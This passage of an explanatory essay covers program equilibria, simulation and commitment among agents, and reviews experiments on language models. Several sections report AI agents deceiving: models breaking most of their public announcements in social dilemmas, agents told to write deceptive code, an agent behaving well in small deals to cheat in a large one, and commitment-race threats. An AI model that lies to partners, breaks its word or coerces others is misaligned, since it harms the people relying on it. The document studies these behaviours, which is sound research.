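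In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 1. Suppose player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only some of the time. All of these are program equilibria:

| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 2 |
| Two times in three | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Half the time | 1 | 2.5 |

In the last row, player 1 gets no more than it would if both players always defected, so the whole gain from transparency goes to player 2. The theorem gives no basis for choosing among the rows, or between them and mutual defection.

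Transparency can even leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of two firms can deal normally, which adds 1 to its own earnings and 2 to the other's, or obstruct, which adds nothing for either. Dealing normally is always better for a firm, so without programs both do it and each earns 3. Now suppose each firm submits a program that can read the other's, and both programs obstruct half the time against an exact copy and always against anything else. Each firm earns 1.5 on average. A firm that switched to another program would earn at most 1, because the other firm's program would always obstruct, so neither firm gains by switching.

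Oesterheld told Filan in an interview that more opportunities for good equilibria often mean more equilibria, which typically makes things harder. Agents that can commit credibly still have to agree on what to commit to. If each agent writes a program that accepts only the outcome that agent likes best, both may end up defecting.

Less information about the other agent may help. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers programs that see only a noisy number measuring how different they are. In one example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number is at or below that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

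If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its own program cooperates 80% of the time and the other player's program cooperates 90% of the time. The player gains 0.2 because its own program defects more often but loses 0.3 because the other program does, so it is better off keeping its threshold at 1.

For symmetric games in which each player's action contributes separately to the payoffs, the paper proves that, under some conditions on the measure of difference, exactly one equilibrium is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other equilibrium improves one player's payoff without reducing the other's. This equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. But the paper also proves a folk theorem: with a suitably chosen measure, almost any outcome that full transparency allows can occur in equilibrium, including unfair ones. Whoever designs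 the measure therefore has a lot of influence over which bargain the agents reach.

### What simulation can reach

Oesterheld's program may never finish running when there are more than two players. With three players, it simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, so each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. With ε = 5%, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level.

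*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example in which simulating only one of the other players, picked at random, doesn't work either. Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, everyone gets 3. If one defects, that player gets 8 and the others get nothing. Player 1 can leave the payoffs alone, or take 3 from either player 2 or player 3 and give it to the other.

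If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gets 11, or 8 if player 1 punishes it. Its payoff falls below 6, to 5, only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 also defects in response. But player 1 must then avoid punishing player 3 for helping. If player 1 simulates only one of the other two players and sees it defect, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was responding to the other's defection.

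Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of rounds already played. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence. Each simulated program then counts fewer earlier rounds, so the process has to end. The simulations give the program the whole history of the simulated rounds, including which program defected first.

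| Setting | Outcomes that simulation can reach |
|---|---|
| Shared random numbers | Any feasible outcome that gives every player more than their minimax payoff |
| Separate random numbers, each act contributing separately to payoffs | Also a broad range, including cooperation in the three-player example |
| Separate random numbers, other games | More than Oesterheld's original program reaches, but not everything in Tennenholtz's theorem |

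The shortfall in the last row applies to simulation-based programs in general, not just to those Cooper and colleagues designed. Exactly which outcomes such programs cannot achieve is still an open question.

### Paying to simulate

In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game with Alice's savings, only Alice can inspect the other side, and she must pay $7,000 to learn what Bobble's AI will do. If she trusts the AI, she and Bobble each gain $25,000 if it cooperates, but it takes her $100,000 if it defects.

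Suppose the AI defects with probability *d*, and measure payoffs in thousands of dollars. Trusting the AI blindly is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* to Alice. Testing it first, and trusting it only if it passes, is worth 25(1 − *d*) − 7. The two are equal when *d* is 7%. If the AI defected less often, Alice would stop testing, and Bobble could then profit from a dishonest AI. An honest AI is always worth 25 to Bobble, while a dishonest one is worth 150 if Alice trusts it blindly and nothing if she tests it. Bobble is therefore indifferent between an honest and a dishonest AI when Alice trusts blindly one time in six.

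In the resulting equilibrium, Alice tests five times in six and the AI defects 7% of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, while both get nothing if she walks away. The same calculation works for other prices:

| Price of a test | AI defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
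| $15,000 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $20,000 | 20% | $0 | $25,000 |

Alice tests equally often at every price. When testing becomes cheaper, the AI defects less often instead.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* suggests that a trustee might make its robot easier to understand, or help pay for the simulation. Going by the payoffs in the table, Bobble benefits from bringing the price below $20,000 but not from reducing it further. However, the equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists, and a lower price makes her more willing to test. At $7,000, she won't test the AI if she thinks it has less than a 28% chance of cooperating. At $1,000, that threshold falls to 4%, so Bobble needs much less of her trust to get the AI tested.

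Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If both players would gain from letting the trustee commit openly to an act, and simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, then allowing simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both than any in the original game. The proof assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate and also reveals the outcome of any random choices.

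Simulation can also make both sides worse off. In one example, two people can start a business that earns them 100 each. The second person then protects their share with a four-letter password. The first could gain another 100 by guessing it, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail, so they don't try. If the first person can cheaply simulate the second, they learn the password and steal the money. The second person foresees this and refuses to start the business.

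Reading the other side can also hurt the reader, even when it is free and voluntary. Here the reader picks the row, and the reader's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the other player, so the reader normally expects Left, picks Down and gets 2. But if the other player expects the reader to simulate them, they can choose Right, knowing that the reader's best reply is Up. The reader then gets 1 and the other player gets 2. Like Schelling's house buyer, the player who is easier to predict gains at the reader's expense.

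### Whether the disclosed code is the code that acts

An agent could show its partner one program and run another, or change the program after the partner has read it. Duclaux and colleagues study this problem in a model where a program may receive only partial information about the other. A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always swap their program for one that acts differently but gives the other side the same information. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

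A hitchhiker's program has such deviations if it can tell the driver's tests from a real ride.

Hardware can partly solve this problem. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated part of a computer that protects the code inside from tampering, even by whoever runs the machine. It can also give outsiders cryptographic evidence of which code it is running, a process called *remote attestation*. Someone who has read a program can compute its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the one the hardware reports. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, cite tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which this protection reduced performance by no more than 7%, which makes it practical for large language models.

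The protection isn't perfect. Researchers have extracted secrets from such environments, for example by observing timing and patterns of memory use. Attestation also covers only the code inside, so a hitchhiker's promise to pay is reliable only if the attested program alone controls the money and its owner can't replace it through an update before the payment is due. Even then, the owner could switch off the machine, so the driver may still want a deposit held somewhere else.

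An agent can know which file another agent is running without knowing what that agent will do, especially if the file is a neural network. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose writing policies as source code and using language models to interpret them. No method can verify the behavior of every program, and a language model's interpretation is only approximate, so a cleverly written program might mislead it.

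A proof that a computer can check would be more reliable. Duclaux and colleagues put their results into Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. Language models wrote most of the code, but readers don't have to trust the models because Lean checks every step. The work took about two months and 159,000 lines of code, although many of the programs it analyzes are only a few lines long. Proving that a large agent will keep a promise could be far harder, unless its designers build it with that proof in mind.

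### Disclosing private information

Agents may want to keep their code private because it can contain trade secrets or, as in the business example, a password. Schlegel and Sun study a related problem in selling information. A buyer wants to inspect a secret before paying for it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to buy it. If the secret is equally likely to be worth $100,000 or nothing, a buyer who hasn't seen it would pay at most $50,000.

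The proposed solution is an agent that can commit to forgetting. The buyer's agent inspects the secret inside a trusted execution environment, which deletes what the agent has learned unless the buyer pays. The buyer can then offer up to $100,000 for a secret that turns out to be valuable. In the model, forgetting is a move that the other players can see, and an agent can't recover what it has forgotten.

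The driver could use the same method to inspect a hitchhiker's code. Her program would read the code inside the protected environment, report only whether the hitchhiker will pay, and delete the rest. In the business example, one partner could check how the other's program treats partners without learning the password. This works only if no copy of the information gets out, so both sides have to trust the hardware.

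### Getting to an equilibrium

These theorems show that if everyone used such programs, nobody would gain by switching alone. They don't show that agents would adopt the programs. Nobody gains by switching alone if everyone always defects, either, since someone who replaces a constant defector with FairBot still gets a payoff of 1 from every other defector.

But FairBot loses nothing by the change either. If a share *s* of the population consists of FairBots and the rest always defect, a FairBot averages 1 + *s* and a defector gets 1. So a FairBot does better than defectors if there is at least one other FairBot, while Gauthier's constrained maximizers could need to make up a third of the population or more, because they sometimes misjudged others. If reading another program lowers its payoff by *k*, FairBot does better only when *s* is greater than *k*. Oesterheld's program does better only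 when *s* is greater than ε/(1 − ε), or about 5.3% when ε is 5%.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs in which those with above-average payoffs became more common. Every run that started from a random mixture ended in full cooperation, but the cooperative programs were present from the start and all the programs could read each other perfectly. In most runs, some unconditional cooperators survived alongside FairBot, since the two do equally well when nobody defects. Defectors could invade a population of only unconditional cooperators.

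*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports an experiment in which two neural networks started with random weights and took turns learning the best response to each other. They generally ended up defecting, even though cooperative equilibria existed. Networks that were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents found partly cooperative equilibria.

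## Experiments with learning agents and language models

A theorem about programs does not show whether an agent that learns from experience, or a language model told to look after its own interests, would ever end up using one of those programs. The neural networks mostly learned from each other to defect, which suggests that such agents might not, and several older results suggest the same.

### Learners that miss the bargain

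In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when an ordinary learning agent meets a predictor, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their agents are *value-based*, meaning they estimate the reward from each action, correct these estimates with experience, and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. The predictor knows how often the agent takes each action but can't foresee any single random choice.

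In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box may hold 10 and the other box always holds 5. Suppose the agent takes only the closed box with probability *p*, so the predictor fills that box with probability *p*. Taking one box then brings 10*p* on average and taking both brings 10*p* + 5. Taking both looks better by 5 whatever *p* is, so the learner drifts towards it. But its average reward is

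*p*(10*p*) + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is 10 for an agent that always takes one box and 5 for an agent that always takes both.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner keeps exploring, has accurate estimates in the long run and settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*. This means that every action the agent takes is the best one available, given that it follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A hitchhiker that learned this way over many rides would likewise learn to keep its money.

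In Newcomb's problem, an agent that stops exploring may keep taking only one box, because it no longer checks what the second box would add. Other learners never settle on a choice. In one problem, Death waits in whichever of two cities it expects the agent to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose by a fair coin toss, which a learner can't do if it always favors the option it currently estimates to be best.

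The trouble comes from learning the value of single actions. Bell and colleagues note that agents in earlier work learned the value of whole policies instead, and usually reached the policy with the best average result.

They also suggest, in a discussion of self-driving cars, that it might matter whether a policy is simple and therefore predictable to people. They didn't test this, and in their main driving example predictability is a drawback, because other drivers who know that a car always drives cautiously may cut in front of it.

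Reinforcement learners did not converge to cooperation even when they were transparent to each other, according to a 2020 study by A. Hutter described in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). Programs written by people also had trouble using transparency. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament, every program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyze that code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. The organizers of a successor tournament in 2014 gave the programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents instead.

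### Reading a policy from its code

Language models can read code that the programs of 2013 could not. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve models on 239 programs from a public library that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a given program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers then ran each program to get the right answer.

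They repeated the test after removing comments and class names, and again after replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string, so that a model couldn't recognize "tit for tat" from its label. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning first | All names scrambled, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | – | 87.6 | 84.2 |
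| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 72.6 | 83.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5 | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2 | 82.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 49.4 | 80.1 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2 | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

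The first two models reason before answering without being told to. Telling the others to reason first made a large difference, raising Mistral Small from below 50% to nearly 80%. Scrambling the names lowered the strongest models' scores by only a few points. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

The models were significantly less accurate on programs that make random choices. Part of this gap may come from the task itself. A program with a 5% chance of defecting in each round has about a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting, so even a model that understood the program perfectly would often give the wrong answer.

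If a driver could read hitchhikers with 88% accuracy, o4-mini's best score in any version of the test, hitchhikers would still do far better by becoming payers. At the usual stakes, a payer would expect $879,120 and a refuser $120,000. But nobody had written the library's strategies to fool a reader, and many hitchhikers would have a reason to fool the driver. The models also had to answer only one narrow question about each program.

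A predictor may not need access to an agent's code. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tried to forecast what an unfamiliar agent would do in bargaining games from a few of its earlier games, without access to its code or instructions. They trained their system on games between 13 language models and tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. These agents all used closely related models but differed in their prompts and rules.

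The system predicts an agent's next move from the offers made so far, the text of the conversation, and the internal state of a small language model that has read both. It uses this internal state instead of the small model's own prediction because the internal state was more informative. When the system had 16 earlier games to learn from, adding the internal state improved forecasts of whether an agent would accept an offer by about four points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, and reduced the error in forecasting the agent's next bargaining offer by 14%. The complete system did better than a large language model that received the earlier games and had to predict the next move directly.

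Others can learn to predict an agent somewhat from its past games even if it does nothing to help them, so it has less to gain from simplifying itself. But these forecasts are reliable only to the extent that the next game resembles the past ones. An agent could behave well in 16 small deals so that it can cheat in a large one.

### What agents write when others can read it

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, two agents each wrote a Python program, and the programs then played ten turns of a game with access to each other's code. Before writing its next version, an agent could study its opponent's last program and the results so far. All the agents were copies of Kimi K2, and each pairing had ten separate runs.

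The two games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colors. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own color but loses 2 if the opponent takes one, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

The agents had three kinds of instructions. Selfish agents tried to maximize their score. Cooperative agents did too, but without deceiving or exploiting anyone. Deceptive agents could mislead opponents through the logic or appearance of their code.

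Another model, GPT-4o, classified what the programs did. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses against their opponents' latest tricks and were the most likely to copy an opponent's ideas. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. The selfish agents mixed attack and defense. One deceptive agent in the Coin Game wrote a program that simulated the opponent's reply to each of its possible moves and picked the move that led to the best score.

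Agents of every kind generally scored best against cooperative partners. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited those partners only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore the opponents they were trying to fool. These results are mildly encouraging for an agent that wants to be both readable and cooperative, provided it also defends itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten rounds. The agents discovered that versions of tit for tat worked well and were hard to exploit, so they dropped the code that analyzed opponents. They probably weren't simplifying themselves to become predictable and win a bargain, although it looks that way. If they had been, one would expect some sign of it in the Coin Game too, but in that game, which needs spatial planning, the programs became more complicated until the last round.

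After the first round, the programs also relied less on the opponent's code and more on its past behavior. The agents still responded to each other between rounds, and the judge classed only 9.9% of later strategies as developed independently. An agent's code may therefore matter most at the first meeting, before the agent has a record of behavior.

To see which kind of agent would survive in the long run, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated how a population of the three would evolve. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the share of type *i* and *A* is the table of average payoffs, the share changes at the rate

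*x<sub>i</sub>*[(*Ax*)<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sup>T</sup>*Ax*].

The first term in the brackets is the type's own average payoff and the second is the population's, so a type spreads when it does better than average. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over whatever the starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code made cooperation possible in that game but did not guarantee it, which is broadly consistent with the theory of program equilibrium.

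In these experiments, the agent writes a program that can't change during a round, but the agent can replace it before the next one. The agent never faces a temptation like that of Parfit's hitchhiker, who can refuse to pay the driver after reaching the city.

### Policies written in plain language

Glass replaced code with ordinary English in the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, where each player's strategy is a short document. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and must either split them equally with a recipient or keep them all. A language model reads both documents and determines which choice the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself.

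Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the last, and values *v* units at ln(1 + *v*). Keeping everything is worth ln 61, or 4.11, and half is worth ln 31, or 3.43. By sharing, the dictator therefore loses 0.68 and the recipient gains 3.43. Glass calls the ratio of the recipient's gain to the dictator's loss, about 5.07, the exchange rate. A strategy still gains by sharing with five more recipients if that persuades one more dictator to share with it.

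The main tournament had nine strategies. Its results follow from how often each one shared and how often others shared with it, out of nine:

| Strategy | Shares with | Gave | Received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators who aren't too generous to takers | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
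| Conditional cooperator | Anyone who follows a norm of reciprocity | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Anyone who seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Anyone whose copies would share with each other | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Anyone whose choices depend on the recipient | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| Generous | Everyone | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

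Conditional sharing did well, and both unconditional strategies did badly. Selfish saved 0.68 each time it kept everything, but almost every other strategy could see that it was selfish and kept everything in return. Generous would share however the others behaved, so three of the conditional strategies took from it and it lost shares.

The table also shows how much a strategy can lose by being misread. Conditional cooperator and Intelligence were equally generous, but one more dictator shared with Conditional cooperator, and that decision put it 3.43 points ahead. If a dictator misreads a cooperative document and keeps everything, the recipient loses about as much as it would by sharing five times with players who give nothing back. So a strategy should put more effort into making itself clear than into judging others perfectly.

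Glass checked Claude Opus 4.6's decisions with two other judges. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 79 of the 81 pairs and Claude Fable 5 on 78. All the disagreements concerned fine distinctions, such as whether sharing with "intelligent" players counts as reciprocity. In eight rounds, Fable 5's safety filters flagged the harmless text of Chivalry as a cybersecurity threat, so an older model decided those rounds instead.

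Agreement among three judges shows that the documents are readable, but the judges may share habits of interpretation. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule becomes circular, as Danielson found with constrained maximizers. The rule allows both copies to share, but it also allows both to take. The judge chose sharing. Glass thinks whoever wrote such a document would have meant this, which is plausible, but it makes Mirror's success depend partly on a reader's goodwill.

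Even clear and well-meaning policies can clash. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous to discourage subsidizing takers, while Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Each therefore punishes the other, although both would share with most cooperators. Glass calculated how a population would develop under strong pressure to adopt successful strategies. About 80% of random starting points led to a mixture of Mirror, Conditional cooperator and Cooperation coalition. The rest led to a mixture in which Chivalry protected the unconditional sharers. Everyone in either population shares almost all the time, so it matters very little which norm prevails, but two agents committed to different norms still lose a great deal when they meet.

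These results depend on what the players value. If money had no diminishing returns, splitting 60 units would create no extra value and the exchange rate would be 1, at which cooperation has no advantage. They also depend on who else is playing. Glass drew his strategies from earlier tournament entries and suggestions by AI models, and he points out that for any strategy, someone could write another that recognizes it and treats it badly. As in program games, everyone being selfish is also an equilibrium.

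The larger limitation for the question of self-binding is that the judge carries out each strategy exactly as written, so a player that has submitted Mirror can't keep the money when its turn comes. Glass has shown that a legible and binding policy of reciprocity can be worth having, at least among these nine. But the players in his tournament are documents, so none of them could have decided to adopt or abandon such a policy.

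### Announcements that bind nobody

Language models often break their word when they have a turn at which they can do so. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced to the group what it would do, and then chose its action after hearing the others. Breaking an announcement carried no penalty, but the others saw what had happened and could trust the agent less in the next round.

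The same model could keep most of its announcements in one game and break almost all of them in another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits the bill equally, so each member gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all are better off if everyone orders a cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game, but only 15.3% in the Weakest Link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the Weakest Link game, but broke 61.9% of them in a game where someone has to volunteer to give up some reward for the group. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across games.

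In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans already described the deviation more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues point out that these plans are model-generated text and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision. The procedure may also have encouraged the behavior, because the instructions told each agent to maximize its own outcome and asked separately what it intended to do and what it would say in public. Shi and colleagues warn against treating the rates as estimates for systems in ordinary use.

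Agents that broke their announcements weren't always exploiting the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each on average, close to the 3.00 each would earn if everyone ordered the cheap meal. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but all ordered the expensive meal and earned 2.00 each.

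Agents sometimes became more honest with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, Claude and GPT agents broke nearly every announcement at first but kept most of them by the end. In the volunteering game, however, the share of announcements that GPT agents broke rose from 10% to more than 30%.

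Some agents gained nothing from honesty alone. When Claude and GPT agents played the Diner's Dilemma together, both usually began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. This made their defection easy to predict, and their stated trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they earned 2.00 in every round.

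Llama agents did worse because they took the other agents' announcements seriously. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the others earned 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 while they earned 2.37. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others said they would, but they ordered the expensive one anyway. It did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games, because one player's trust didn't directly transfer money to the rest.

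*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of single-round games, found a similar pattern in nine models, which departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. But the experimenters had chosen those announcements. An agent that ignores a promise someone else made on its behalf isn't clearly breaking its word, so the later experiment is better evidence about promises. In most cases the models' written reasoning didn't mention that they were breaking a promise, which suggests that they had simply picked the action with the best payoff.

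The announcements in both experiments weren't commitments in the sense used here, because they didn't change which actions the agent could take or the penalties for taking them. Neither experiment therefore shows that language models can't keep commitments. Like Parfit's man in the desert, the agents could say anything, but unlike him, they didn't reveal whether they were lying.

### Choosing to be bound

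Agents behaved differently when their agreements could be enforced. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, and instructed each model to maximize its own points.

In Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark, the recent models nearly always defected in a single round with no further help, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the games. Glass cites the benchmark for a finding that stronger reasoners defect more readily, but Tewolde and colleagues attribute that finding to earlier studies.

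They then added one of several arrangements to each game. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but could see each new partner's recent behavior and, in one version, the behavior of that partner's earlier partners. The other arrangements let players hand their decision to a mediator or sign a contract.

A contract transfers points between players according to what they do. Suppose that, in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the program games, a lone defector must give the cooperator *t* points. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − *t*. Against a defector, cooperating earns *t* and defecting earns 1. If *t* is more than 1, cooperating earns more in both cases.

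A mediator can achieve something similar without transferring any points. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player who expects the other to delegate gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by acting independently. Delegating to this mediator is much like submitting a program that cooperates only with a copy of itself.

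Each model had to design a mediator or a contract, and the group then voted on the proposals and played the game with the winning one. This table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
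|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partners only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. The theory therefore doesn't explain why contracts and mediators worked so much better than reputation. The models seem to have been poor at using a partner's history. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, so a good record did little to help an agent.

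The experiments with mediators and contracts come closest to showing agents that choose to bind themselves. The same models nearly always defected when nothing held them to an agreement, so such large gains suggest that they often used the mediators and contracts. They also usually justified their choices by their own payoff, which is why a selfish hitchhiker would leave a deposit with a bank.

Avoiding predictability can lower an agent's payoff. In some cases, GPT-4o identified delegating to the mediator as its best choice but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Its average payoff with a mediator was 24%, compared with 87% for the best model.

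However, when Tewolde and colleagues had another model check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, making one's strategy easy for others to read was among those that almost never appeared. The models had little need for this with mediators and contracts, whose terms everyone could see. It could have been useful when future partners would look at an agent's record, but the models didn't seem to think of it there either.

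Glass suggests that models which defect against an opaque opponent might cooperate conditionally once they can read its policy. If so, they defect in a single round partly because they can't see that policy. The idea is reasonable, and the success of mediators fits it, since a mediator's whole plan is public. But his own tournament can't confirm it, because the language model there was carrying out someone else's policy and had no stake in the result. A better test would let models with their own payoffs read each other's binding policies before playing a single round.

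Even that would test only how agents respond to commitments. No agent in the experiments described here could edit its own standing instructions, memory or weights before a bargain, and none of the experiments observed agents in ordinary use. An agent that signs a contract binds itself with an outside device, like Schelling's bet. Writing a new Python program each round is closer to self-modification, but the agent that writes the program stays the same.

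An experimenter could test whether an agent would change itself by letting it rewrite the instructions that will govern its later choices before it meets a partner. Rewriting them would carry some penalty, and the partner would be able to read them in only half the trials. If the agent made itself trustworthy only when the partner could read the instructions, that would be good evidence that it did so to win the bargain. Once the partner had done its part, the experimenter could offer the agent a chance to undo the change.

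## The risk of committing too early

The language models that wrote programs for each other could replace a bad program before the next round, but an agent that has truly bound itself can't change its policy. Parfit's hitchhiker faces little risk from this, because he knows what the driver wants and what it will cost him. An agent that expects to bargain with strangers over things it doesn't yet understand, however, could easily bind itself to the wrong policy. It would then suffer *lock-in*, meaning that it would remain bound even after learning that the commitment was bad.

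Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents may have a strong incentive to skip the obvious precaution of thinking before they commit. In a *commitment race*, each agent gains by committing before the other does, so each commits before it has thought enough.

### How a race starts

The argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences. In Kokotajlo's usage, such an agent ignores how its options came about. If a thief offers to sell back a painting stolen from the agent, the agent considers only whether the painting is worth the price.

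Kokotajlo calls agents like this both cowards and bullies. They give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them, unless they are worried about their reputation. They also make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate.

When two agents that can make binding commitments meet, whichever commits first changes the other's incentives, and the other adapts. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. Similarly, an agent that commits to rejecting anything below 90% of a pie leaves the other a choice between 10% and nothing.

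Both agents can foresee this, so both want to commit before they learn what the other has done. Thinking longer would lead to a better commitment, but the advantage of going first pushes them to commit sooner than would be best for them jointly. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to end the game and claim the larger share of a growing pot. Both do well if they let the pot grow, but each gains by stopping just before the other would.

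In everyday life, concern for reputation often keeps agents from giving in to threats. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully can expect to lose it again tomorrow, so even a child who cared only about consequences would refuse. Kokotajlo thinks this protection may fail when a single encounter matters enough. Repeated games don't reliably solve the problem either, because they have many equilibria and an agent that commits first may be able to pick the one it prefers.

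One objection is that people seldom threaten each other or fight ruinous battles, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo replies that software could change its own code to make far more drastic commitments than people can, and could more easily prove it had made them. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat was harmless only because she couldn't bind herself to carry it out. People do threaten and fight each other where no authority stops them. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than people are.

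Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as making many commitments at once. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit to anything. He isn't certain that committing too early is a big problem, and he doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome.

### What counts as being first

Whether an agent gains from a commitment depends on whether the other agent knows about it before choosing, not on which of them commits earlier. Suppose agent A commits on Monday and agent B commits on Friday without having heard about it. B's choice is not a response to A's, so A gains nothing from committing earlier. Now suppose that B reads A's code on Sunday and works out what A will do on Monday. B knows about the commitment before A has made it, and if B responds only to consequences, it gives way.

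An agent can therefore lose the race by being good at prediction. In the integer game, the updateless agent foresaw that the human would write 9, so it settled for 1.

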